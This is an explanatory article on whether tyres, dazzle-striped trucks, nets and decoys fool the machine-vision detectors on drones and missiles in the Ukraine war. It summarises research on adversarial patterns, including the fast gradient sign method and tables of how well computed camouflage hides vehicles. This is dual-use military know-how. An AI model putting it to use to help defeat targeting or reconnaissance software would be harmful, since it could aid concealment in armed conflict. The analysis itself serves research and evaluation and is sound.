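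The timing supports this explanation. No tyres had appeared after repeated Ukrainian drone attacks on Engels-2, but they were noticed days after the first land strike by a Neptune on 23 August. However, the missile's reported range was about 400 km, too short to reach Engels-2 without modification, and Ukraine's allies did not let it fire their similar Storm Shadow missiles into Russia. If The War Zone is right, Russia was preparing for a weapon that could not yet reach the base. Crews also had to remove the tyres before each flight, and the tyres would feed any fire.

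### What Schuyler Moore said

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, discussed the tyres at a think-tank event in Washington on 13 September 2024. With tyres on a plane's wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (transcript in CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024).

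The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented this as the US military's confirmation of Russia's purpose, but her quoted words describe only how vision models in general handle a picture of a plane from above. She named no model and gave no error rate. She said soldiers need to be able to label new pictures and retrain a model themselves, because if retraining takes six months, the other side can replace the tyres with something else the next day.

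Published tests make her claim plausible but do not show how large the effect would be. A patch of random noise on each plane roughly halved AP in Adhikari and colleagues' test, but barely lowered it for the larger YOLO models in the Xi'an benchmark. Tyres can cover much more of a plane than such a patch. A car tyre is about 0.65 m across, or roughly two pixels in a satellite image at 0.3 m per pixel, so tyres would darken or speckle a wing without changing its outline. Researchers could test the effect directly, because commercial satellites have photographed the bombers at Engels-2 both with and without tyres.

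### The June 2025 raid

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with more than 100 small drones launched from containers smuggled into the country. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) found tyres on the wings of aircraft under attack at Olenya in the far north. At Ivanovo, drones landed on two A-50 radar planes, one with tyres on its wings and the other with what looked like sandbags. The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) includes a frame from a drone's camera showing a Tu-22M3 bomber with tyres and rubber matting on its wings.

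These drones reached aircraft that carried tyres, but people were flying most of the drones. The Security Service of Ukraine (2025), which carried out the raid, said its best operators had gathered at a control point to fly them. It also said that some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route using artificial intelligence, a claim The War Zone could not confirm. Software can follow a route without recognising a bomber, so even the drones that lost contact may not have tested whether tyres work against recognition software.

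Satellite images confirmed the destruction of at least ten bombers, compared with the 41 aircraft that Ukraine claimed to have hit. The tally does not separate aircraft with tyres from those without. According to The War Zone, some observers studying images of the raid seem to have mistaken tyres for scorch marks.

### Striped trucks from May 2026

On 30 May 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a KamAZ truck covered in contrasting stripes, according to United24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. Two days later Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described photographs of KamAZ and Ural trucks in two designs, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and the other with a swirling, leaf-like pattern. Both designs covered most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres, which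 the simulated whole-car textures leave bare. Newdick could not tell whether the white paint lay over black or the usual dark green.

The two designs may have appeared at about the same time, since Newdick already had photographs of both on 1 June. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, suggested instead that the swirls might be a later design in an evolving series.

A Russian blogger's caption to a photograph shared on 31 May calls the zebra stripes painted on Russian trucks an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. Another blogger named the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that reportedly costs $6,000 and that Ukraine had been using since the spring. Ukraine was hitting Russian supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, and the monitoring group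 Tochnyi located 130 such strikes in May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of a report in The Telegraph.

### How much the drones do without a pilot

Stripes can fool software only at a stage of the attack where software has to recognise a truck. RFE/RL reports that a Hornet operator picks an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then strikes it without further steering. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* describes operators confirming or changing targets that the drone has identified. This lets one person supervise several drones. A truck that the software fails to flag might therefore go unnoticed if the operator is watching another drone's video.

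During the final approach, the stripes probably matter much less. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes the usual form of machine vision in this war as software that stores an image of the chosen target and follows the target even if it moves. Such a tracker does not need to identify the target as a truck, and high contrast may even make it easier to follow. A Russian military channel quoted in iDNES.cz's *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony* doubted that black and white stripes against soil and vegetation would confuse automatic tracking.

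The American institute judged in June 2025 that neither side had used AI drones at scale and that drones with machine vision still could not tell targets apart without human help. A Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested them for almost two years called the technology "raw". The cameras on small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, could not recognise targets 500 m away. Final guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The institute also cited reports that Russia was testing a drone that chose its own targets and struck without an operator's approval.

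That assessment predates the Hornet drone. In July 2026, Todd Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory at UT Austin still described battlefield drones as flown by remote human operators, though it expected AI to take over more of the work (*Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, 2026, drawing on an article in The Economist). A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. Russian bloggers credited a newer version, the Hornet-2, with identifying targets independently, according to a Ukrainian report from November. Brave1 has reason to stress human control, and the bloggers may overrate a drone used against their own side. Most drones probably still depend on a pilot, while software helps a smaller number search for targets on supply roads.

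### Whether stripes should work

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. For Russian vehicles, these might include dark green paint and the letter "Z". If its training pictures contain no stripes, he expects it to perform worse on a striped truck. He said military software has to be narrow, because a detector trained on army buses must not report school buses. A narrow detector may make more errors on oddly painted vehicles. Humphreys also thinks the tactic may be more effective than many people realise.

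Published tests of unfamiliar paint give mixed results. In Liu and colleagues' study, random coloured squares halved how often one detector found a simulated car but affected most other detectors much less. In Xie and colleagues' study, a detector still recognised a prototype car with a swirling wrap much like the leaf patterns on the trucks. It is therefore unclear whether the trucks' paint would make them harder for Ukraine's detectors to find.

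Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Developers would have to retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern, which would require more retraining. Newdick notes that developers can train such software quickly in a digital environment. They could render trucks in hundreds of random paint schemes before encountering any of them, though it is unclear how well this would prepare a detector for the next scheme used in the field. Branka Marijan, a researcher interviewed in the France 24 article, warned that training too heavily on one pattern could make the software flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

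Stripes also make a truck much more conspicuous to people. Newdick thinks they are useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to look, even through a camera, and that developers could train a drone to search for them. Being conspicuous is a serious weakness on roads that army and civilian vehicles share, because a drone operator there has to decide whether a truck is military, and civilian trucks don't have these stripes.

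Marijan said that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on a thermal camera, because it does not change how the truck looks in infrared. Defense Express added that an operator using such a camera might not even notice the stripes. On a sunny day, though, the stripes could show up faintly as warm and cool bands, because dark paint absorbs more sunlight than white, but they would fade at night. The France 24 article also quotes Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, as saying that the outcome depends on how a drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces the heat signature.

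According to UNIAN's *Росія почала наносити на судна "безглуздий" деформуючий камуфляж*, Defense Express argued that dazzle paint was designed to mislead naval rangefinders and made sense only for large ships at long distances. This objection carries less weight because a drone's detector does not have to judge a truck's range or course from its outline. Even if dazzle paint fails at its original purpose on land, it might still affect detection software.

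### Sightings since July 2026

In August 2026, UNIAN reported that a Russian cargo ship, the Mechta S, was photographed in Istanbul with dazzle paint on its hull. UNIAN assumes the paint was again meant to hinder AI-guided drones.

Later that month Petro Andriushchenko, head of the Ukrainian Centre for the Study of the Occupation, reported that Russian forces had begun painting military trucks orange instead of blue. TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* quotes him as unsure whether this was an autumn fashion, a shortage of blue paint or an attempt to confuse drones. OBOZ.UA's *Россияне начали красить военные машины в другой цвет* suggests that the trucks are meant to pass for road-maintenance or utility vehicles. That would work in nearly the opposite way to the stripes, because it relies on a human operator hesitating to strike a civilian.

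In November, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) described pickup trucks with uniformed dummies and mock machine guns beside supply roads, probably placed to draw drones with machine vision. These are decoys, like the inflatable and wooden ones both armies use. UNN notes there are no reliable data on how well they work. The reports don't show whether the stripes spread after the summer or the units that tried them stopped using them.

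### No known computation and no comparison

Nobody has publicly linked the tyres or the stripes to a pattern optimised against a detector. iDNES.cz describes the stripes as amateurishly painted, and the photographed trucks do not share one design. Photographs can't rule out that the stripes were computed, since a computed pattern may also be black and white. But published adversarial patterns tend to depend on exact colours or positions, which a soldier with a brush would struggle to reproduce. The tyres at Engels-2 lay in various arrangements, and crews had to put them back after every flight.

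Russia could have run such a search against a public detector and hoped that the pattern transferred, or tried to extract the software from a captured weapon. The War Zone reported in 2023 that Russian forces had recovered a Storm Shadow missile largely intact and sent it for study.

Measuring the effect of the stripes would require comparing the share of painted trucks that drones hit with the share of ordinary trucks hit on the same roads in the same weeks. Neither figure is public. 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військову техніку в інший колір* gives Ukraine's claim of 137,804 vehicles destroyed since the full-scale invasion, but doesn't break the total down by paint.

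Even a breakdown might not show whether the paint works. If 5% of the trucks on the supply roads had stripes in a month with 130 strikes, as in May, and the paint had no effect, about six or seven of the trucks hit would be striped. If the paint halved the risk, about three would be. But even with useless paint, three or fewer would be striped about 11% of the time by chance, so one month's data could not distinguish the two cases.

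Strike videos are also poor evidence, because Ukraine chooses which to release and they leave out trucks that the software never flagged. A video of a striped truck being hit would not show whether software or a person had found it. Ukraine's developers could measure the stripes' effect directly by running a drone's detector on recordings of striped and ordinary trucks filmed from the same height and in the same light. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new Russian camouflage, but declined to give specifics.

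## Military research and the comparison with decoys

The purpose of the tyres and striped trucks in Ukraine has to be inferred, but defence researchers in at least four countries openly publish work on computed patterns. Some want to hide their own forces from an opponent's software, while others want to learn whether an opponent could fool theirs. None of their papers reports that an army has adopted a computed pattern, and most of the tests took place on a screen.

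### Who publishes, and for what purpose

The US Army Research Laboratory funded *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, and two of its researchers are co-authors. The paper presents the restyled vehicles as a realistic threat for testing detectors and lists defence intelligence among the fields that rely on vehicle detection.

An earlier study supported by the laboratory, *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024), deals more directly with concealment and names military camouflage as a possible use. The team examined how much less effective an attack becomes if a crew has to be able to make the pattern and still drive the vehicle. They computed whole-car textures for simulated aerial images against three detectors at once, then repeated the search under restrictions.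 The table gives the percentage of detected vehicles that the pattern hid, minus any that it made newly visible.

| Pattern | Renderer used in the search | More realistic renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole car, any colours | 95.8 | 70.0 |
| Windows left clear | 75.8 | 44.4 |
| Windows left clear, blocks of about 15 cm, five fixed colours | 12.7 | 44.6 |
| Whole car, random blocks of about 15 cm, five fixed colours | 3.2 | 20.2 |

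Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that practical patterns work less well. In the more realistic renderer, however, the whole loss came from leaving the windows clear, and the coarse blocks and fixed colours did not weaken the pattern further. The practical pattern also did better there than in the renderer used to compute it. The detectors had trained on images from the renderer used to compute the pattern, so they were probably weaker on the more realistic one, where even random blocks hid a fifth of the vehicles. The computed pattern itself therefore contributed about 24 points.

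At TNO in the Netherlands, Adhikari and colleagues wrote in 2020 that ground forces have to conceal themselves from the air, and proposed adversarial patches as an alternative to camouflage nets. TNO has also worked on detection, most recently by training a detector to recognise vehicles under nets and branches.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, from Fraunhofer IOSB, describes adversarial camouflage as both a potential capability for friendly forces and a threat in an adversary's hands. It also suggests using its patterns to probe one's own detectors. The team presented the work at a military communications conference in Bath in May 2026 and explicitly makes no claim that the patterns physically conceal anyone. Also in Germany, Schwegmann and Hübner (2024), in *Counter AI methods against visual reconnaissance*, call it "absolutely necessary" to think about concealing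 one's own units from AI. They review computed patterns and a simpler approach: finding out which features a classifier relies on and covering them.

Several Chinese teams include researchers from military institutions. Those from the National University of Defense Technology worked on the tunable infrared patch, and those from the Academy of Military Science and the army's engineering university worked on patterns meant to deceive both detectors and people. The infrared patch team says it wants to protect military assets.

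A paper's stated aims are weaker evidence of military involvement than its authors' affiliations, because researchers often mention military uses to explain why a problem matters. Yan and colleagues write that shielding personnel from automatic detection matters in military scenarios, and *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (2022) states its purpose in its title. Such statements don't show that an army asked for the work.

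### How much an attacker has to know

Zhang and colleagues at RAND studied a scenario in which an enemy hides a valuable object from American forces. The forces use software to search camera images, radar images and intercepted radio traffic, and people check only what it flags. Before testing patches outdoors, the team measured how much the enemy would need to know about the software to fool it.

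They trained a small network to sort CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, into ten classes such as cars and ships. It got 73% of them right. They then altered the pictures with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel x by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the network's error L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

An attacker who doesn't have the real network can train a stand-in and use its directions instead.

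| What the attacker knows | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the network's weights | 8% |
| Training pictures and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training pictures only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so the first two attacks left the network useless. Even the attacker who knew nothing cut accuracy by 55 points, 85% of the 65-point drop achieved with full knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that any stand-in network learns much the same things as the original. When they blurred the stand-in's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy after the attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

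Knowledge of the detector probably matters more for camouflage than for this attack, because a patch covers only part of the object, whereas this attack altered every pixel. In the Xi'an benchmark of aircraft patches, patches computed on other detectors typically had 91% as much effect on YOLOv2 as its own patch, measured relative to the noise control. For the Swin detector, the figure was only 35%. All the benchmark's detectors were trained on the same photographs, which a real attacker may not have.

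RAND tested two ways to limit what an attacker knows about a network. The first split the training pictures among three networks, so that a spare could replace one whose weights had leaked. These networks were weaker, scoring 10% to 12% under an attack that left the network trained on all the pictures at 18%. The second scrambled the pixels before they reached the network, which made the attacks less effective but cut normal accuracy by 20%. RAND still advises the US military to protect its weights and training pictures, though it concedes in a note that disclosing them gave the attacker only a minor advantage in this test.

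The protection that secrecy offers depends on whether armies train their own detectors. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests six versions of YOLO and two transformer detectors on military vehicles, seen from the air and the ground, to find out whether large military training sets are still necessary. The researchers warn that models trained on civilian data may do poorly on such vehicles. But if publicly available detectors are good enough, an attacker can download a model similar to the one on the drone.

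### RAND's case for simpler methods

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that cheaper, more practical and more effective non-adversarial methods are often available. For cameras, they based this conclusion on the Jeep trial and the football-field estimate. They never compared a patch with a net or a tarpaulin.

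Their only side-by-side comparison used speech. A program identified 100 Mandarin speakers from recordings with 82% average accuracy. A computed disturbance that people can hardly hear lowered this to 70%. Adding plain static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32%. Even a 10% reduction in the sampling rate, which the ear can't notice, did serious damage. Only turning down the volume did less than the computed attack, leaving accuracy at 75%.

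The comparison is unfair to the computed attack. Its inventors designed it to make speech-to-text programs write down the wrong words, and RAND applied it to speaker identification without adapting it. An attack computed against the speaker program might have done much better. The result still shows that a crude change can beat a sophisticated one designed for a different kind of program. For vehicles, the equivalent crude change would be a random pattern, but in the best-controlled tests, computed patterns worked better than random ones. The infrared stickers, for example, hid real cars far more often than random shapes did.

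The knowledge requirement RAND describes is a better argument for simpler methods. A net needs no information about the opponent's software, while the most effective patterns need a copy of the detector or a closely related model. The price of printing a pattern doesn't include the work of obtaining that model.

### What low-flying drones changed

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues compared their trial with a sensor 250 km away and assumed that three kinds of sensor might be in use. Small drones have since brought the camera much closer. The Fraunhofer team writes that military reconnaissance increasingly runs detectors on unmanned platforms, often as the first stage of a process that ends with a human operator. A cheap drone may also lack radar to cross-check its camera images.

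Both changes weaken the basis for RAND's pessimism about vehicle-sized patterns. A roof panel too small to matter in a satellite image is large enough to affect a detector when filmed from a few tens of metres up. But that is low even for a small drone, and the drone's camera also shows the sides of the vehicle. A person watching the video is more likely to notice a garish pattern at that height.

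Video quality matters as much as distance. Two US air-defence officers, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, write in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that electronic interference and air defences have pushed both sides in Ukraine towards expendable drones with low-resolution video. Poor video blurs a computed pattern, but it helps a decoy by making its flaws harder to see.

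### How decoys work

Unlike camouflage, a decoy is meant to be found and mistaken for a real target. According to Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European land-force commanders, its success depends on how closely it resembles the real object, where it stands and what it costs. In the 1999 Kosovo war, Serbian forces used decoys that included inflatable bridges, but they put some decoys in places without roads, which made them unconvincing. Robitaille also cites a rule of thumb that a decoy should cost less than the equipment it imitates and take less effort to set up than the enemy spends on finding or destroying it.

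The benefit depends on how often the enemy takes the decoy for the real thing. Suppose there are D decoys for every real vehicle, and the enemy attacks each decoy q times as readily as a real vehicle. The share of strikes that fall on real vehicles is then

1 / (1 + qD)

With three decoys per vehicle (D = 3), each as likely to be attacked as a real vehicle (q = 1), a quarter of the strikes hit real vehicles. If the enemy is half as likely to attack a decoy as a real vehicle, the share rises to 40%, and if it is a tenth as likely, the share rises to 77%.

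*The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, repeats a newspaper's claim that three decoys per real system raise the enemy's use of munitions by 70% and halve the damage to real systems. If damage is proportional to strikes, then 1.7 / (1 + 3q) = 0.5, so q is 0.8, meaning each decoy draws 80% as many strikes as a real system. The claim is therefore consistent with good decoys, but the article describes no trial. The article also states that one decoy per real system raises survivability by 40%, a figure from a 2012 Chinese newspaper article. Robitaille attributes the same figure to the Chinese army, so the two mentions probably share one source.

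Modern decoys also imitate more than shape. Robitaille describes a decoy M270 rocket launcher, made of synthetic silk with built-in heat sources, that copies the real launcher's radar and thermal signatures. A heater gives a decoy a thermal signature, but its radar echo depends on metal or other reflecting surfaces. Decoys also lack the tracks a heavy vehicle leaves, unless their owners put them where real equipment has stood.

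### What is documented in Ukraine

Russia published a video of a drone homing in on what looked like a Ukrainian M270 rocket launcher. According to Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield*, it was an inflatable designed by Viktor Talanov, a former bouncy castle maker. Others could check this claim against the footage, but it comes from an interview with Talanov, who sells decoys.

Alexander and Burlison describe Ukrainian imitations of the Patriot air-defence system made of painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. Crews stay nearby to move the pieces so that the site looks occupied. Reviewers can sometimes recognise such a decoy by looking closely at the strike video, but by then the enemy has spent time and a weapon on it, and the real unit may have moved.

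Alexander and Burlison also treat inflated Russian claims as evidence that decoys work. Russia claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and up to five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* makes the same argument about HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. By mid-2022 Russia claimed to have destroyed 44, but Ukraine had received only 16.

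The HIMARS total must include at least 28 false claims, but it doesn't show that decoys caused them. Pilots overcount, two units may claim the same strike, and governments exaggerate. The Patriot figures are weaker evidence, because a battery has several launchers and a radar, and Russia may count the loss of one part as a destroyed system. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys* acknowledges that outsiders don't know how many decoys Ukraine uses. Alexander and Burlison also argue that American units should get decoys, which gives them a reason to read the numbers favourably.

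None of these accounts includes a test of detection software on a decoy. Robitaille expects AI to become better at spotting errors in texture, shadow and shape, which is plausible for sharp pictures. But software trained on photographs of real tanks has not learned to tell them from inflatable ones, and might well report both as tanks.

### Trials of nets and foliage

Field evidence on ordinary camouflage is old. Robitaille quotes a 1999 US Army field manual that summarises military studies from the 1980s and 1990s. They found that camouflage, concealment and deception "greatly reduced correct target attacks", particularly when decoys were part of the plan. The quoted summary gives no rates, and it doesn't isolate the effect of a net because the studies combined several methods. Robitaille describes only one individual trial, a 1987 NATO exercise in which a decoy that imitated several signatures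 misled a helicopter pilot at 200 m. These results concern people, since neural-network detectors came much later.

The best figures for software come from TNO. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They tested it on 303 real photographs from the web, which showed seven of those types in camouflage. To retrain the detector, they used an image-editing model to add nets, branches and other camouflage to the training pictures, so it never trained on a real camouflaged vehicle. As a control, they covered parts of the training pictures with plain black bars.

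The table gives mean AP over the vehicle types, in per cent, averaged over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Test photographs | Trained on uncamouflaged vehicles | Black bars added | Generated camouflage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Multispectral covers | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

Retraining recovered 55% of the performance lost to netting and 62% of the performance lost to foliage, without reducing performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. Retraining with black bars alone gave more than half of the improvement for netting, so a large part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

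Multispectral covers, which are designed to counter several kinds of sensor, were the exception because the editing model had learned little about their appearance. After the team adapted the model with 14 pairs of pictures and doubled the share of generated images, the score for these covers rose to 79.8, but the overall score on camouflaged vehicles fell from 69.9 to 64.9.

The study used photographs rather than a field trial. Most were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle is plainly visible, and the detector's main difficulty was naming the right type. The results therefore provide little evidence about hiding vehicles. From the air, a net may hide a vehicle much better or, if it leaves a recognisable outline, hardly at all.

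### The three methods side by side

| | Adversarial pattern | Net or foliage | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error sought | Missed target | Missed target or wrong vehicle type | False target |
| Effect on human viewers | Usually conspicuous; whether subtle patterns escape a search is unknown | Harder to see, but large objects may keep their outline | Often convincing in poor video, less so on close review |
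| Effect on other sensors | Printed colours do little to radar or thermal cameras; special films alter the heat image | Unknown for ordinary nets; multispectral covers aim to reduce several signatures | Heat sources and reflecting materials can imitate real signatures |
| Cost | No published price; an unrestricted wrap needs special equipment | Unknown | €30,000 to €150,000 for conventional types; unknown for improvised ones |
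| Mobility | A wrap or roof sheet moves with the vehicle; strips on the ground don't | Slow to put over large objects; unknown while driving | Most of Talanov's inflatables go up in minutes and are easy to move |
| After the opponent retrains | Two computed attacks kept 66% and 87% of their success rate in digital tests; unknown on real vehicles | Kept 45% (netting) and 38% (foliage) of their effect on naming the type | Unknown |

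The prices come from Robitaille, and the judgement about wraps comes from Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, who rated each design for production cost, installation and operation without giving prices or consulting crews. Their practical pattern scored best because a crew could apply it as stickers in a few colours.

Whether a decoy is worth its price depends on the value of what it protects. A hypothetical €30,000 decoy for a €3 million launcher pays for itself if it lowers the launcher's risk of destruction by one percentage point. For a €100,000 truck, it would have to lower the risk by 30 points. Decoys therefore suit scarce, expensive systems, while a cheap camouflage pattern could be worthwhile on ordinary trucks even if it worked only occasionally.

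A camouflage pattern can also act as a decoy. RAND's patches caused false detections, which made them poor camouflage but could make them useful as decoys against software. The Fraunhofer team mentions physical decoys as a future use of its patterns, and Zhang and colleagues left this possibility to later work. A person checking the alert would see a coloured sheet and dismiss it, so such a patch would waste the reviewer's time but would rarely draw a missile unless the weapon chose its own target.

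### How long each method lasts

Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversarial attack works only once if the opponent discovers it, because retraining a model against a known example is easy. They estimate that a software update takes hours, while training personnel takes weeks. Repainting a truck might take longer than updating the software.

The digital tests behind the table suggest that retraining is less decisive than this. The thermal coat kept 87% of its success rate and CamoShift kept 66%, even after the detector had trained on their patterns. Retraining worked much better in RAND's radar test, where the reflector was always in the same place. Training a detector to resist one captured pattern is easier than training it to resist every pattern a method can produce.

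In principle, nets should stay effective longer than patterns, because a detector can be trained to ignore the misleading information a pattern adds but not to recover the information a net removes. The percentages in the table are not comparable, although they show the reverse. Stein and colleagues measured how well the detector named vehicles in close-up photographs, while the other teams counted missed people and vehicles. CamoShift also moved the vehicle within one of the two images.

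The opponent may take longer to discover the pattern than to update the software against it. The software raises no alert for a vehicle it misses, so the opponent has to find the vehicle some other way, such as by checking a sample of the pictures in which the software found nothing. If an analyst checks 1% of those pictures at random and the patterned vehicle appears in 20 of them, the chance of checking at least one that shows it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If it appears in 100 pictures, the chance is 63%. A conspicuous pattern is at a disadvantage because an analyst who opens the right picture will recognise both the vehicle and the trick.

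Decoys are discovered sooner than adversarial camouflage. Zhang and colleagues point out that false alarms immediately give the detector's operators examples to train it on. The training helps only if decoys and real vehicles look different in the drone's images. If they look much alike, a detector that learns to reject decoys will also reject some real vehicles. Rejecting 60% of the decoys while missing 20% of the real launchers, for example, would save the operators many wasted strikes, but the decoys would then also be helping to hide real launchers, as camouflage does.
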